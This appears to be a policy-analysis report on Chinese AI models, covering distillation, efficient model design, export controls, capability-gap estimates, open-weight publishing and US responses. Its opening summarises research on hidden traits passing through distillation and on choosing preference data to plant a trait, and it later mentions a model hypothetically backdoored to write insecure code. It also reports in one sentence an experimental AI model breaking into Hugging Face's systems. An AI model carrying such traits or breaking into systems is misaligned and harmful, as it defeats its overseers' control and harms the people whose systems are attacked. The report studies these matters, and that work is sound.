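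The experiments mostly fit this explanation. The trait did not pass from a small OpenAI model to one of Alibaba's Qwen models, but it did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share their starting weights. The effect is fragile even between matching models. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

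DeepSeek and Moonshot start training their large models from their own random values, so Claude's hidden traits should not reach them by this route. The risk is greater among models built on the same published weights, such as when an American company builds a product on Kimi and then trains it further on the outputs of another Kimi model.

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) suggests a second route. It describes a way to select examples from an ordinary set of preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better) so that models trained on the selection pick up a chosen trait, even though no single example displays it. The method worked on models of different designs. But someone had to choose the examples with that trait in mind, so the result is better evidence about sabotage than about what a developer's model would pick up by accident from a rival's answers.

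A model's refusals may be hard to copy. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers collected the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages and trained three open models on the safe refusals, expecting this to make the models harder to jailbreak. On a separate test, all three became easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points, which suggests that a model can learn the wording of a refusal without learning when to refuse. The models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers adjusted only a small part of their weights, so a large developer might get better results.

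Some safeguards can't pass to a student because they are separate from the teacher model. Fable 5's classifiers run beside the model, and when they block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifiers make it harder to collect dangerous answers from Fable 5, but a student trained on its other answers would not have them. The student's developer would have to build new ones, and anyone running a published copy could leave them out.

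## How scarce computing power changed model design, and how large the gap is

Even with distillation, Chinese developers have had to train their base models on fewer or weaker chips than their American rivals. They have become known for needing less computing power, especially since DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. V3 uses only part of its weights for each word, does much of its arithmetic with low-precision numbers, and keeps a compressed record of the preceding text.

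### Using part of the model for each word

Most of a language model's parameters are in blocks that process one token at a time. In a dense model, every token passes through all of these blocks. A mixture-of-experts model divides them into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. In most of V3's layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts, and one more expert handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token.

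The number of operations needed to train a model depends on how many parameters it uses for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained on a similar amount of text to DeepSeek's V3, uses 11 times as many parameters per token. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, while V3 took 2.788 million on H800s and performed at least as well. Llama therefore also needed about 11 times as many GPU hours, so the difference in active parameters can account for nearly all of DeepSeek's saving.

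Experts that a token skips still take up memory, so the design saves arithmetic but not memory. This suits a chip such as the H20, which is weak at arithmetic but has plenty of memory. The design works less well when the links between chips are slow, because the experts are spread across many chips and each token has to travel to the right ones and back. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 cores on each H800 for moving data, and scheduled the transfers to overlap with calculations. These measures are probably the most direct effect of the export controls on V3's design.

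### Arithmetic with shorter numbers

Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's large multiplications. The 8-bit numbers take up half the space, and an H800 multiplies them twice as fast. This extra speed does not count against the chip under the US export rules, because it does not raise the chip's total processing performance (TPP).

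Eight-bit numbers cause rounding errors because eight bits can represent only 256 different values. The software first divides a group of numbers by a common factor to fit them into the available range. If one number in the group is much larger than the others, the others lose precision, and if it is a million times larger, they round to zero. DeepSeek gave each small group its own factor, so an extreme value affects few others, and added up the results at higher precision.

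### Compressing the attention memory

When a model produces the next token, each of its layers compares the latest token with all the earlier ones. For every earlier token, the layer needs keys, which determine how relevant that token is, and values, which carry the information to pass on. Recalculating them every time the model produces a token would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a KV cache.

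V3's attention has 128 heads, which make separate comparisons. In the ordinary form of attention, each head would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each, or 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores 512 numbers from which it can reconstruct all the keys and values, plus 64 that help encode the token's position, making 576. For a text of 100,000 tokens, with 61 layers and two bytes per number, the totals are:

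- V3's form: 576 × 61 × 100,000 × 2 bytes, or about 7 GB
- ordinary form: 32,768 × 61 × 100,000 × 2 bytes, or about 400 GB.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a single user's text would fill five of them in the ordinary form. Few developers still used that form by 2024. In Llama 3.1, groups of heads share keys and values, an idea that Google researchers published in 2023. With eight groups, a layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, and the same text would need about 25 GB. DeepSeek's design reduces memory use less than fourfold compared with the grouped form its rivals used.

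A smaller cache lets each chip hold more conversations at once, which helps on any chip with a lot of memory relative to its arithmetic power. But it also requires some extra arithmetic. All 128 heads work on the same 576 numbers, so V3's attention does about 240 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about one for ordinary attention. In the time it takes to read a byte, an H800 can do about 295 16-bit operations, while an H20 can do only 37. V3's attention therefore suits the H800, the chip DeepSeek trained it on. On an H20, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so the attention step runs at most about nine times as fast as ordinary attention, though it reads 57 times less data.

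### What V3's training figures leave out

DeepSeek estimated that V3's official training run cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour. Many readers took this for the cost of building the model, but DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and trial runs, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of chips. heise online's *DeepSeek* concludes that it is probably a small part of the total bill.

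The chip-hour figure is more informative than the dollar figure because it matches the number of operations expected from V3's size and the amount of text it was trained on. It supports the claim that one training run was cheap, but gives little evidence of what a company needs before it can attempt such a run.

### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 changed

DeepSeek used the computing power it saved to build a larger model. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, three times as many as for V3.

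V4 can take in a million tokens at once, so the main change is in its attention memory. The model alternates two kinds of attention layer. One kind merges the entries of every four tokens into one, leaving 250,000 entries for a million tokens, and reads only the 1,024 that seem most relevant. The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and reads all of the roughly 7,800 that result. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve the exact wording of the most recent text.

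DeepSeek estimates that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the attention memory of V3.2, its December 2025 model. It also estimates that this memory is about 2% of what a common design with eight groups of attention heads would need. For V4-Pro, that is roughly 5 GB instead of 250 GB. DeepSeek compressed the memory further in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which it says is partly intended to lower the cost of running agents, models that work through long tasks with software tools.

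V4 also stores its experts' weights as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory. It doesn't yet save calculation time, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

Moonshot AI took a different approach to long texts. The model card for its *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, 69 of which use a method called Kimi Delta Attention. These layers keep a fixed-size table and update it with each token, so their memory does not grow as the text gets longer. A fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a million tokens, and the other 24 layers keep a separate entry for each token.

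Moonshot AI's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored as 4-bit weights, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, a quarter of what they would need at 16 bits. The launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that changes in design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into capability. Outsiders can't check this without repeating the experiments. K3 still takes a lot of computing power to run. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, while K2 used 32 billion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of at least 64 chips.

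Choosing among so many experts creates problems. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chip holding that expert delays all the other chips. V4's training error also jumped repeatedly, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers. It reduced the jumps by limiting those values and by temporarily using slightly older weights for the router whenever a jump occurred. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these remedies work.

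### Whether export controls caused the efficiency

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek's report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to having less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. These statements are good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence that it produced particular designs, and the speakers have an interest in blaming Washington for their models' weaknesses.

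Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research priorities also changed after the 2022 controls, shifting relative to America's toward compression, more efficient ways of running and adapting models, and AI on small devices. Because the comparison was with America, a worldwide rise in interest would not explain the result. But a country with many companies adapting other people's models might have moved the same way without any controls. Most of these topics also concern the use of finished models, whereas V3's savings came largely from how DeepSeek designed and trained it.

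Western developers also used several of these methods, which suggests that scarcity alone does not explain them. Google researchers were publishing large mixture-of-experts models years before the controls, and the French company Mistral released a popular one in December 2023. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025 use both a mixture-of-experts design and 4-bit weights. DeepSeek credits OpenAI for two techniques in V4, including the limit on extreme values. V3's engineering was not unique either, since Interconnects estimated that three to five other laboratories had done such optimisation well.

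K3's mix of attention layers is not unique to China either. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with three fixed-memory layers for every ordinary one, which is close to K3's ratio. South Korean companies can buy Nvidia's best chips. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the most common ratio in 2026 was about one ordinary layer in four. Developers outside China may have copied the idea from Moonshot, which used it in an earlier small model. If so, China's shortage of computing power might explain who tried the idea first, but not why others thought it was worth adopting.

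Developers with plenty of chips can differ widely in how much computation they use to reach similar capability. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10^26 operations, about 100 times as many as DeepSeek used for the March 2025 version of V3. Grok 3 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and V3 scored 137. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took about 4.9 × 10^24 operations and scored 140. OpenAI built this efficient model without a shortage comparable to DeepSeek's, although it did so five months after that version of V3 and may have used its larger models to help train it.

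Price competition, like scarcity, gives developers an incentive to use less computing power. DeepSeek set off a price war in China in May 2024 with V2, the model that introduced its compressed attention, and a company that sells answers cheaply has to produce them cheaply. American developers are not far behind on cost. When the US testing body CAISI (2026) compared V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

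K3 fits the price argument less well. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, over four times DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that K3 was not priced as a discount substitute. A high price would also be expected if Moonshot lacked the chips to serve everyone who wants its model.

The controls probably made efficiency more urgent for Chinese developers, and in a few places, such as V3's handling of slow links, they affected the design itself. They probably did not cause the general turn to efficient models. A method that doubles what a developer gets from each chip is worth more, in absolute terms, to a company with a million chips than to one with ten thousand. Traces in K3 and V4 suggest that Chinese developers gained access to Blackwell chips. When they did, they kept their efficient methods and built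 bigger models.

### Estimates of the capability gap

Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a model's release and the release of the first rival that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this measure to the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

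By the same method, K3 was hardly behind. It outscored GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Artificial Analysis' tests and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that American policymakers had until then been reassured by estimates of a six-to-12-month lead.

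Other tests give much longer lags. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) tested models by having them play the board game Risk against each other under time limits. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did about as well as, or slightly worse than, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released 10 to 13 months earlier.

| Source | Model or models | Lag |
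|---|---|---|
| Calculated from Artificial Analysis' ranking | Kimi K3 | about 5 weeks |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek, for reasoning only | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
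| CAISI, using its own benchmarks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 8 months |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* | Kimi K2.6 | 10 to 13 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of benchmarks alone moves V4-Pro from two months behind to eight. CAISI's scores show where the difference lies:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
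| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (CAISI's unpublished programming tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles that are mostly kept private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the mathematics test, so it is of little use for comparing them. The training text may also have included public test questions, and developers can tune a model to well-known tests. V4 does worst relative to the other models on tasks that DeepSeek could not have prepared it for.

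CAISI uses a method from educational testing to combine the results. It fits a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). On the scale CAISI reports, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4-Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving, V4-Pro would succeed about 25% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 81%.

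CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it ran V4 on its own rented chips, so a careless hosting company can't explain low scores. But it gives equal weight to five subject areas, so the ARC puzzles count as much as three mathematics competitions combined. A different weighting could easily shorten the lag by some months. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules and may have an interest in showing that they work. Epoch has no such stake, and its average lag of seven months is close to CAISI's eight.

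The Risk result deserves less weight because the game rewards speed as well as ability. In the same games, GPT-5.1 beat newer OpenAI models, so a loss does not necessarily show that a model is less advanced.

K3's five-week lag depends heavily on how lag is defined. Any model that beats Opus 4.8 and loses to Fable 5 gets the same figure, whether it barely beats Opus 4.8 or nearly matches Fable 5. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, K3 was about 60% of the way from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Moonshot itself concedes a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both leading American models. Fable 5's safeguards also lowered some of its scores. In one long programming test, they sent 35% of the tasks to a fallback, and K3 scored 42 to Fable 5's 35.

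Epoch AI's two averages measure different gaps. The four-month figure, which its *Open-weight models* dates to May 2026, compares the best open-weight model from any country with the best closed one. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. The seven-month figure compares Chinese models, open or closed, with American ones since 2023. Meta's Llama models were among the strongest open ones in 2023 and 2024, so they shortened the open lag while Chinese developers were further behind. The open figure would have understated China's lag then, but it is a closer approximation now that Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models.

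Release dates also make the gap uncertain. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3 scored 145 on Epoch's index, within the margin of error of o3's 147. Qwen3 came three months after o3's release but seven months after the announcement. American developers may use a model internally or share it with selected partners before releasing it, sometimes for months, as OpenAI did briefly with GPT-5.6. If Chinese developers hold their models back for less time, the lag between public releases understates how far behind they are.

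The gap in general capability in 2026 is perhaps four to eight months, with K3 closer to the leading models on popular tests than on unfamiliar ones. On cyberattack tasks, for example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the leading American models.

### Whether the gap widened as the rules tightened

Chinese developers' lag did not grow steadily after BIS closed the H800 loophole in October 2023, which suggests that the tighter rules did not quickly hold them back. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 15 months after the rule, and on Epoch's index it scored within two points of o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released 11 days later.

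The gap appears to have widened in the second half of 2025. In Epoch's data, the best Chinese score stayed at 145 from July to December, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. Washington had stopped sales of the H20 in April, so the timing fits a shortage of chips. But the margins of error are about plus or minus three points, and Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20 by August. The stall also lasted only a few months, as Moonshot and DeepSeek both released much stronger models in 2026. On cyber tasks, UK AISI's estimate of how far open models lag fell from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder.

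The controls may still have had an effect. Chinese developers stockpiled chips before each rule and rented or smuggled others afterwards, so the rules reduced their computing power late and only partly. They could also learn from American models through published research and distillation, which helps a follower more than a leader. Without the controls they might have closed the gap, in which case a steady lag would count as a success for Washington. The November 2026 rule may provide a better test, because it restricts the rental of Blackwell chips from a known date. Any effect on the lag would appear in 2027 at the earliest, because developers would first release the models they had already trained.

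## Why Chinese developers publish their weights, and who uses them

Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi K3, even though Chinese developers struggle to get the computing power needed to train a model that large. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. If the export controls pushed these companies to release their models openly, the controls also changed what American companies can download. But several other explanations could also account for the open releases.

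### What a developer can gain by publishing

A developer without enough chips to serve many customers loses little by publishing its weights, because it could not have served those customers anyway. Other companies run the model on their own chips, and the developer gains users and a reputation. DeepSeek and Z.ai are in roughly this position, since neither has a large cloud business.

Distrust abroad gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights. Many foreign companies won't send customer data to a model hosted in China but may accept the same model on a server in Virginia. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States.

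Publishing weights may also help with recruitment. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in his 2024 interview that open release earned the company respect and appealed to technical staff. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese laboratories also see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad.

State policy is another reason. The Chinese government was promoting open source before the chip controls, and it recently encouraged universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess academics. In their report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee call open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China.

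Finally, a company can publish a model to lower the price of a rival's product. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that free Chinese models let companies spend less with American developers just as those developers prepare to go public. A free model can also raise demand for something else the publisher sells. Alibaba, for example, rents out cloud computers, and its customers need more of them if they run more models. Meta published its Llama models partly for such commercial reasons and had no trouble buying Nvidia chips, so a company can choose open release even when export controls don't restrict its chip supply.

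### Telling the explanations apart

If a chip shortage were the main reason Chinese developers publish their weights, the companies with the most chips should keep their models closed. ByteDance mostly does. Alibaba published more than 100 models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, but in 2025 it offered its largest model, Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. Baidu, however, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, even though it has its own chips and cloud business and its chief executive had been among China's strongest defenders of closed models.

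Baidu's case is also hard to explain by state policy, because Beijing promoted open source throughout the years when Baidu kept its models closed. Meanwhile, it became harder to charge for an ordinary model once DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away good ones. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before V3, and Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after that model had attracted attention. Beijing probably encouraged a practice that companies had already chosen. Its role may have changed since then. The House committees say that state investment funds and subsidised computing power now help leading developers sustain heavy losses.

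Changes in licence terms also suggest that some developers publish their weights to gain users first and revenue later. DeepSeek's licence for V3 limited large-scale commercial use, while R1 came out a month later under a licence that allows almost anything. The House committees report that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that published only to please Beijing or attract researchers would have little reason to add such a condition. Licence fees would also suit a developer short of chips, because they let it earn money from a model that runs on someone else's hardware.

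The November rule on rented chips could provide a better test of the shortage explanation. If developers that lose rented chips publish more of their models, or publish them sooner, that would support it. Testing the recruitment explanation would require comparing who applies for jobs before and after a company begins to publish. On present evidence, scarce chips and foreign distrust seem to matter most for the start-ups, cloud sales for Alibaba, and competition for Baidu.

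### Did US policy increase the use of open models?

A study of code copying by Jin and colleagues offers some statistical evidence on the effect of US policy. It uses data from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for the weeks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mostly subsidised American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each event, the study uses the number of copies in the week before as the baseline.

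Weekly copies per language-model repository rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series, or one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 in the American series, or one every 83 weeks. The difference was largest around the export rules that directly restricted computing power, as one would expect if the rules caused it.

But the national labels are imprecise because they depend only on the time of day. The study counts a copy as Chinese if someone made it between midnight and 5:59 pm, and as American if someone made it later. GitHub records events in Universal Time. If the study kept those times, its Chinese series includes the whole working day in Europe and India, and the morning in New York. The Chinese series also covers 18 hours of each day, while the American series covers six, so a worldwide surge spread evenly over the day would raise the Chinese figure three times as much as the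 American one. The actual ratio is about 12, so the longer period can't explain all of it, but European or Indian interest might explain some of the rest.

Copying may also have risen for other reasons in the same weeks. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, 24 days after the last event, and the release may have led Chinese developers to copy related code. The October 2022 rule came out on the last day of China's National Day holiday. Many Chinese developers were off work in the week before it, which the study uses as its baseline, so copying should have risen the following week even without the rule. Jin and colleagues also compare these repositories with ones unrelated to language models, which should remove much of any holiday effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 don't include that correction.

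The association rests on only four events, so it is fairly fragile. The study also measures demand for open software, not companies' reasons for publishing weights. The controls could have led Chinese developers to copy more code even if DeepSeek published its weights for unrelated reasons.

### How widely Americans use Chinese models

Nobody has a full count of who uses Chinese models, because companies can run downloaded copies without telling anyone. Download figures are the simplest measure. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on the site were built on Chinese models. But download counts don't show how much a model is used, since a company can download it once and serve millions of people, and one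 engineer's test software may download the same file every night. These figures also predate the strongest Chinese models.

Most figures for 2026 come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August, most of them Chinese. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* (Rogin and Frankel) reports that Chinese models handled close to 60% of OpenRouter tokens from all countries, nearly triple their share in January.

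OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they tend to be developers who compare prices and switch models. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI doesn't appear in the data. American models can also cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren. If open-weight models handled 60% of tokens at a thirtieth of the price, they would account for less than 5% of spending. With a fivefold price difference, they would account for about 23%.

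The House committees warn of the opposite error, that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them on their own machines. Patents also seem to leave out much of this use. Jin and colleagues found that US patents hardly ever mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies refer to both in their papers. The 60% figure is good evidence that Chinese models are popular with price-conscious developers, but it doesn't measure their share of the American market.

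The committees examined three American companies:

- Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the model "fast and cheap", according to Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. The company says it relies overwhelmingly on American models.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has approved several families of Chinese models and sends some internal tasks to Kimi. It treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.
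- Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after the release. It has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. SpaceX bought the company in August and develops its own Grok models, so there is also a commercial reason to switch.

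All three companies gave cost, performance, speed and flexibility as their reasons for choosing models. The committees picked companies whose use of Chinese models had already attracted attention, so the cases can't show how common the practice is.

### The committees' warnings and the replies

The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove, because people can alter a model, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and that users can remove the safeguards.

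Uren finds the discussion of risks "handwavy". He argues that any AI system might have faults that are hard to detect, and that companies should guard against them wherever the model comes from. DoorDash's precautions suggest that some already do. Uren worries more that American developers will lose on price. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, is less confident in companies. He told Smalley that they will ignore security to save money up front (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

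In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology specialist Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. Her argument addresses the worry about data well, since running Qwen on an American server does not in itself send anything to Alibaba. But it does little to address the worry about behaviour, because a model trained to write insecure code for certain users would do so on any server.

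The Huawei comparison is also only partly convincing. A carrier has to send engineers to replace a radio on a tower, while a company using an unmodified model can often switch to another by changing a setting. The comparison works better for a company like Anysphere, which would have to repeat its own training on a new base model.

Chinese models can also help Americans respond to cyberattacks. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the hosted models it tried had blocked the work.

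### How openness reduces separation

Chinese and Western developers have built on each other's published weights, even where governments have restricted trade in chips. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama, and Anysphere later built on Kimi. Governments elsewhere have also funded models built on Chinese ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, had partial government funding and was built on DeepSeek V3. Outsiders learned about the DeepSeek base from the model's configuration files.

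Nobody in China can switch off an open-weight model that an American company has already downloaded. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could shut out every user within hours. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing could do that to a copy of K3 on someone else's server, but they could withhold the next version. A company that relies on regular improvements therefore still partly depends on the developer.

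The company can also change the model by training it further. Jin and colleagues compared nearly 2,000 open-weight models and found that the best altered versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. The company can use the same kind of training to remove political answers or refusals it dislikes. But it can only remove behaviour it has noticed, and retraining a model of K3's size takes far more hardware than most companies have.

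According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a drawback of this freedom is that the developer loses control of the model. If Moonshot found a dangerous fault in K3, it could publish a corrected version, but it could not recall the old one or make anyone install the new one.

### A model of withheld release

Withholding a model avoids this loss of control, but it also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies this trade-off mathematically by comparing four policies: permanent control by the developer, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with few restrictions.

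Commey's model includes sophisticated attackers, such as states, and ordinary defenders. If a developer withholds its AI model, both groups look for a substitute, perhaps by theft, distillation or waiting for a rival's release. Commey assumes that the two searches are independent and that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. A group's chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). Publication gives everyone immediate access, so the expected capability it adds for a group is q × e^(−λt), where q is the AI model's usefulness to that group.

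Withholding a model's weights gives attackers better access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. In the paper's baseline, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year (an average wait of 1.05 years) and defenders at 0.70 per year (1.43 years). If the model is equally useful to both, with q = 1, publishing the weights adds 0.39 to the attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to the defenders'.

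Commey also works through a case in which defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. With a rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders, because most defenders would have found a substitute within the year anyway, while most attackers would not.

Publication is not necessarily the better policy, even when attackers are faster. Commey's model includes a third group, opportunistic attackers, who have few substitutes and gain almost the full benefit of publication. Some damage may also be permanent. In the baseline, early access for defenders ranks first, closely followed by publication with safeguards. These rankings depend on inputs that Commey chose for illustration rather than measured. Permanent control was best in 18.3% of 2,048 input combinations, and that share rose to 32.3% when the inputs could vary more widely.

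If a Chinese developer releases the weights of a comparable model four to eight months after an American one, withholding the American model can delay attackers and defenders by only about that long, provided both can run the Chinese model. That would still leave time to fix vulnerabilities. The delay would be longer for tasks such as cyberattacks, where K3 was well behind the leading American models.

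### American proposals and China's possible retreat

In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without banning it. Reuters' three sources were unnamed, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would be hard to enforce when a company doesn't know what its suppliers' products contain. The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials", which would list a product's components.

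The government has gone further with its own purchases, excluding DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies in an order made public in October. The committees want to extend the exclusion to all Chinese-developed models and to work done under federal contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They would also remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Any such rule would have to define how much retraining makes a Chinese model American, and Composer 2 would be an obvious test case.

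Other proposals aim to provide an American alternative. The committees suggest a national programme to give American open-weight developers public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training, which would amount to authorised distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests letting leading developers cooperate against theft without fear of antitrust law if they publish capable models on a regular schedule. Meta, Nvidia and others already publish models, but Uren considers them weaker than the Chinese ones.

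Beijing may become less willing to let models go abroad. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July 2026 speech, but The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary. China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them. No major Chinese open-weight developer appears to have moved entirely to closed release by late November, and Moonshot published K3.1-Pro that month. So far, developers have only tightened licences and kept individual models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. If Washington shut Chinese models out of much of the American market, developers would lose one of their reasons to publish.

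## Differences in what the models say and judge

An American company that builds a product on Kimi or Qwen also takes on whatever Moonshot or Alibaba trained the model to say about Taiwan, protests or Xi Jinping. Whether it takes on much else depends on what one means by a model's values. At least four things go under that name:

- refusal on political subjects: whether the model answers at all
- omission and slant: whether the answer leaves out or distorts known facts
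- political and moral judgement: whom and what the model praises or condemns
- advice in ordinary dilemmas: what the model recommends to someone who has, say, a sick father and a job offer in another city.

Each needs its own test. A model could refuse every question about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and still give the man with the sick father the same advice as Claude. Another could answer all of those questions but slant every answer. Studies of censorship measure the first two differences, and their results are not evidence about the other two.

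### What Chinese rules ask of a model

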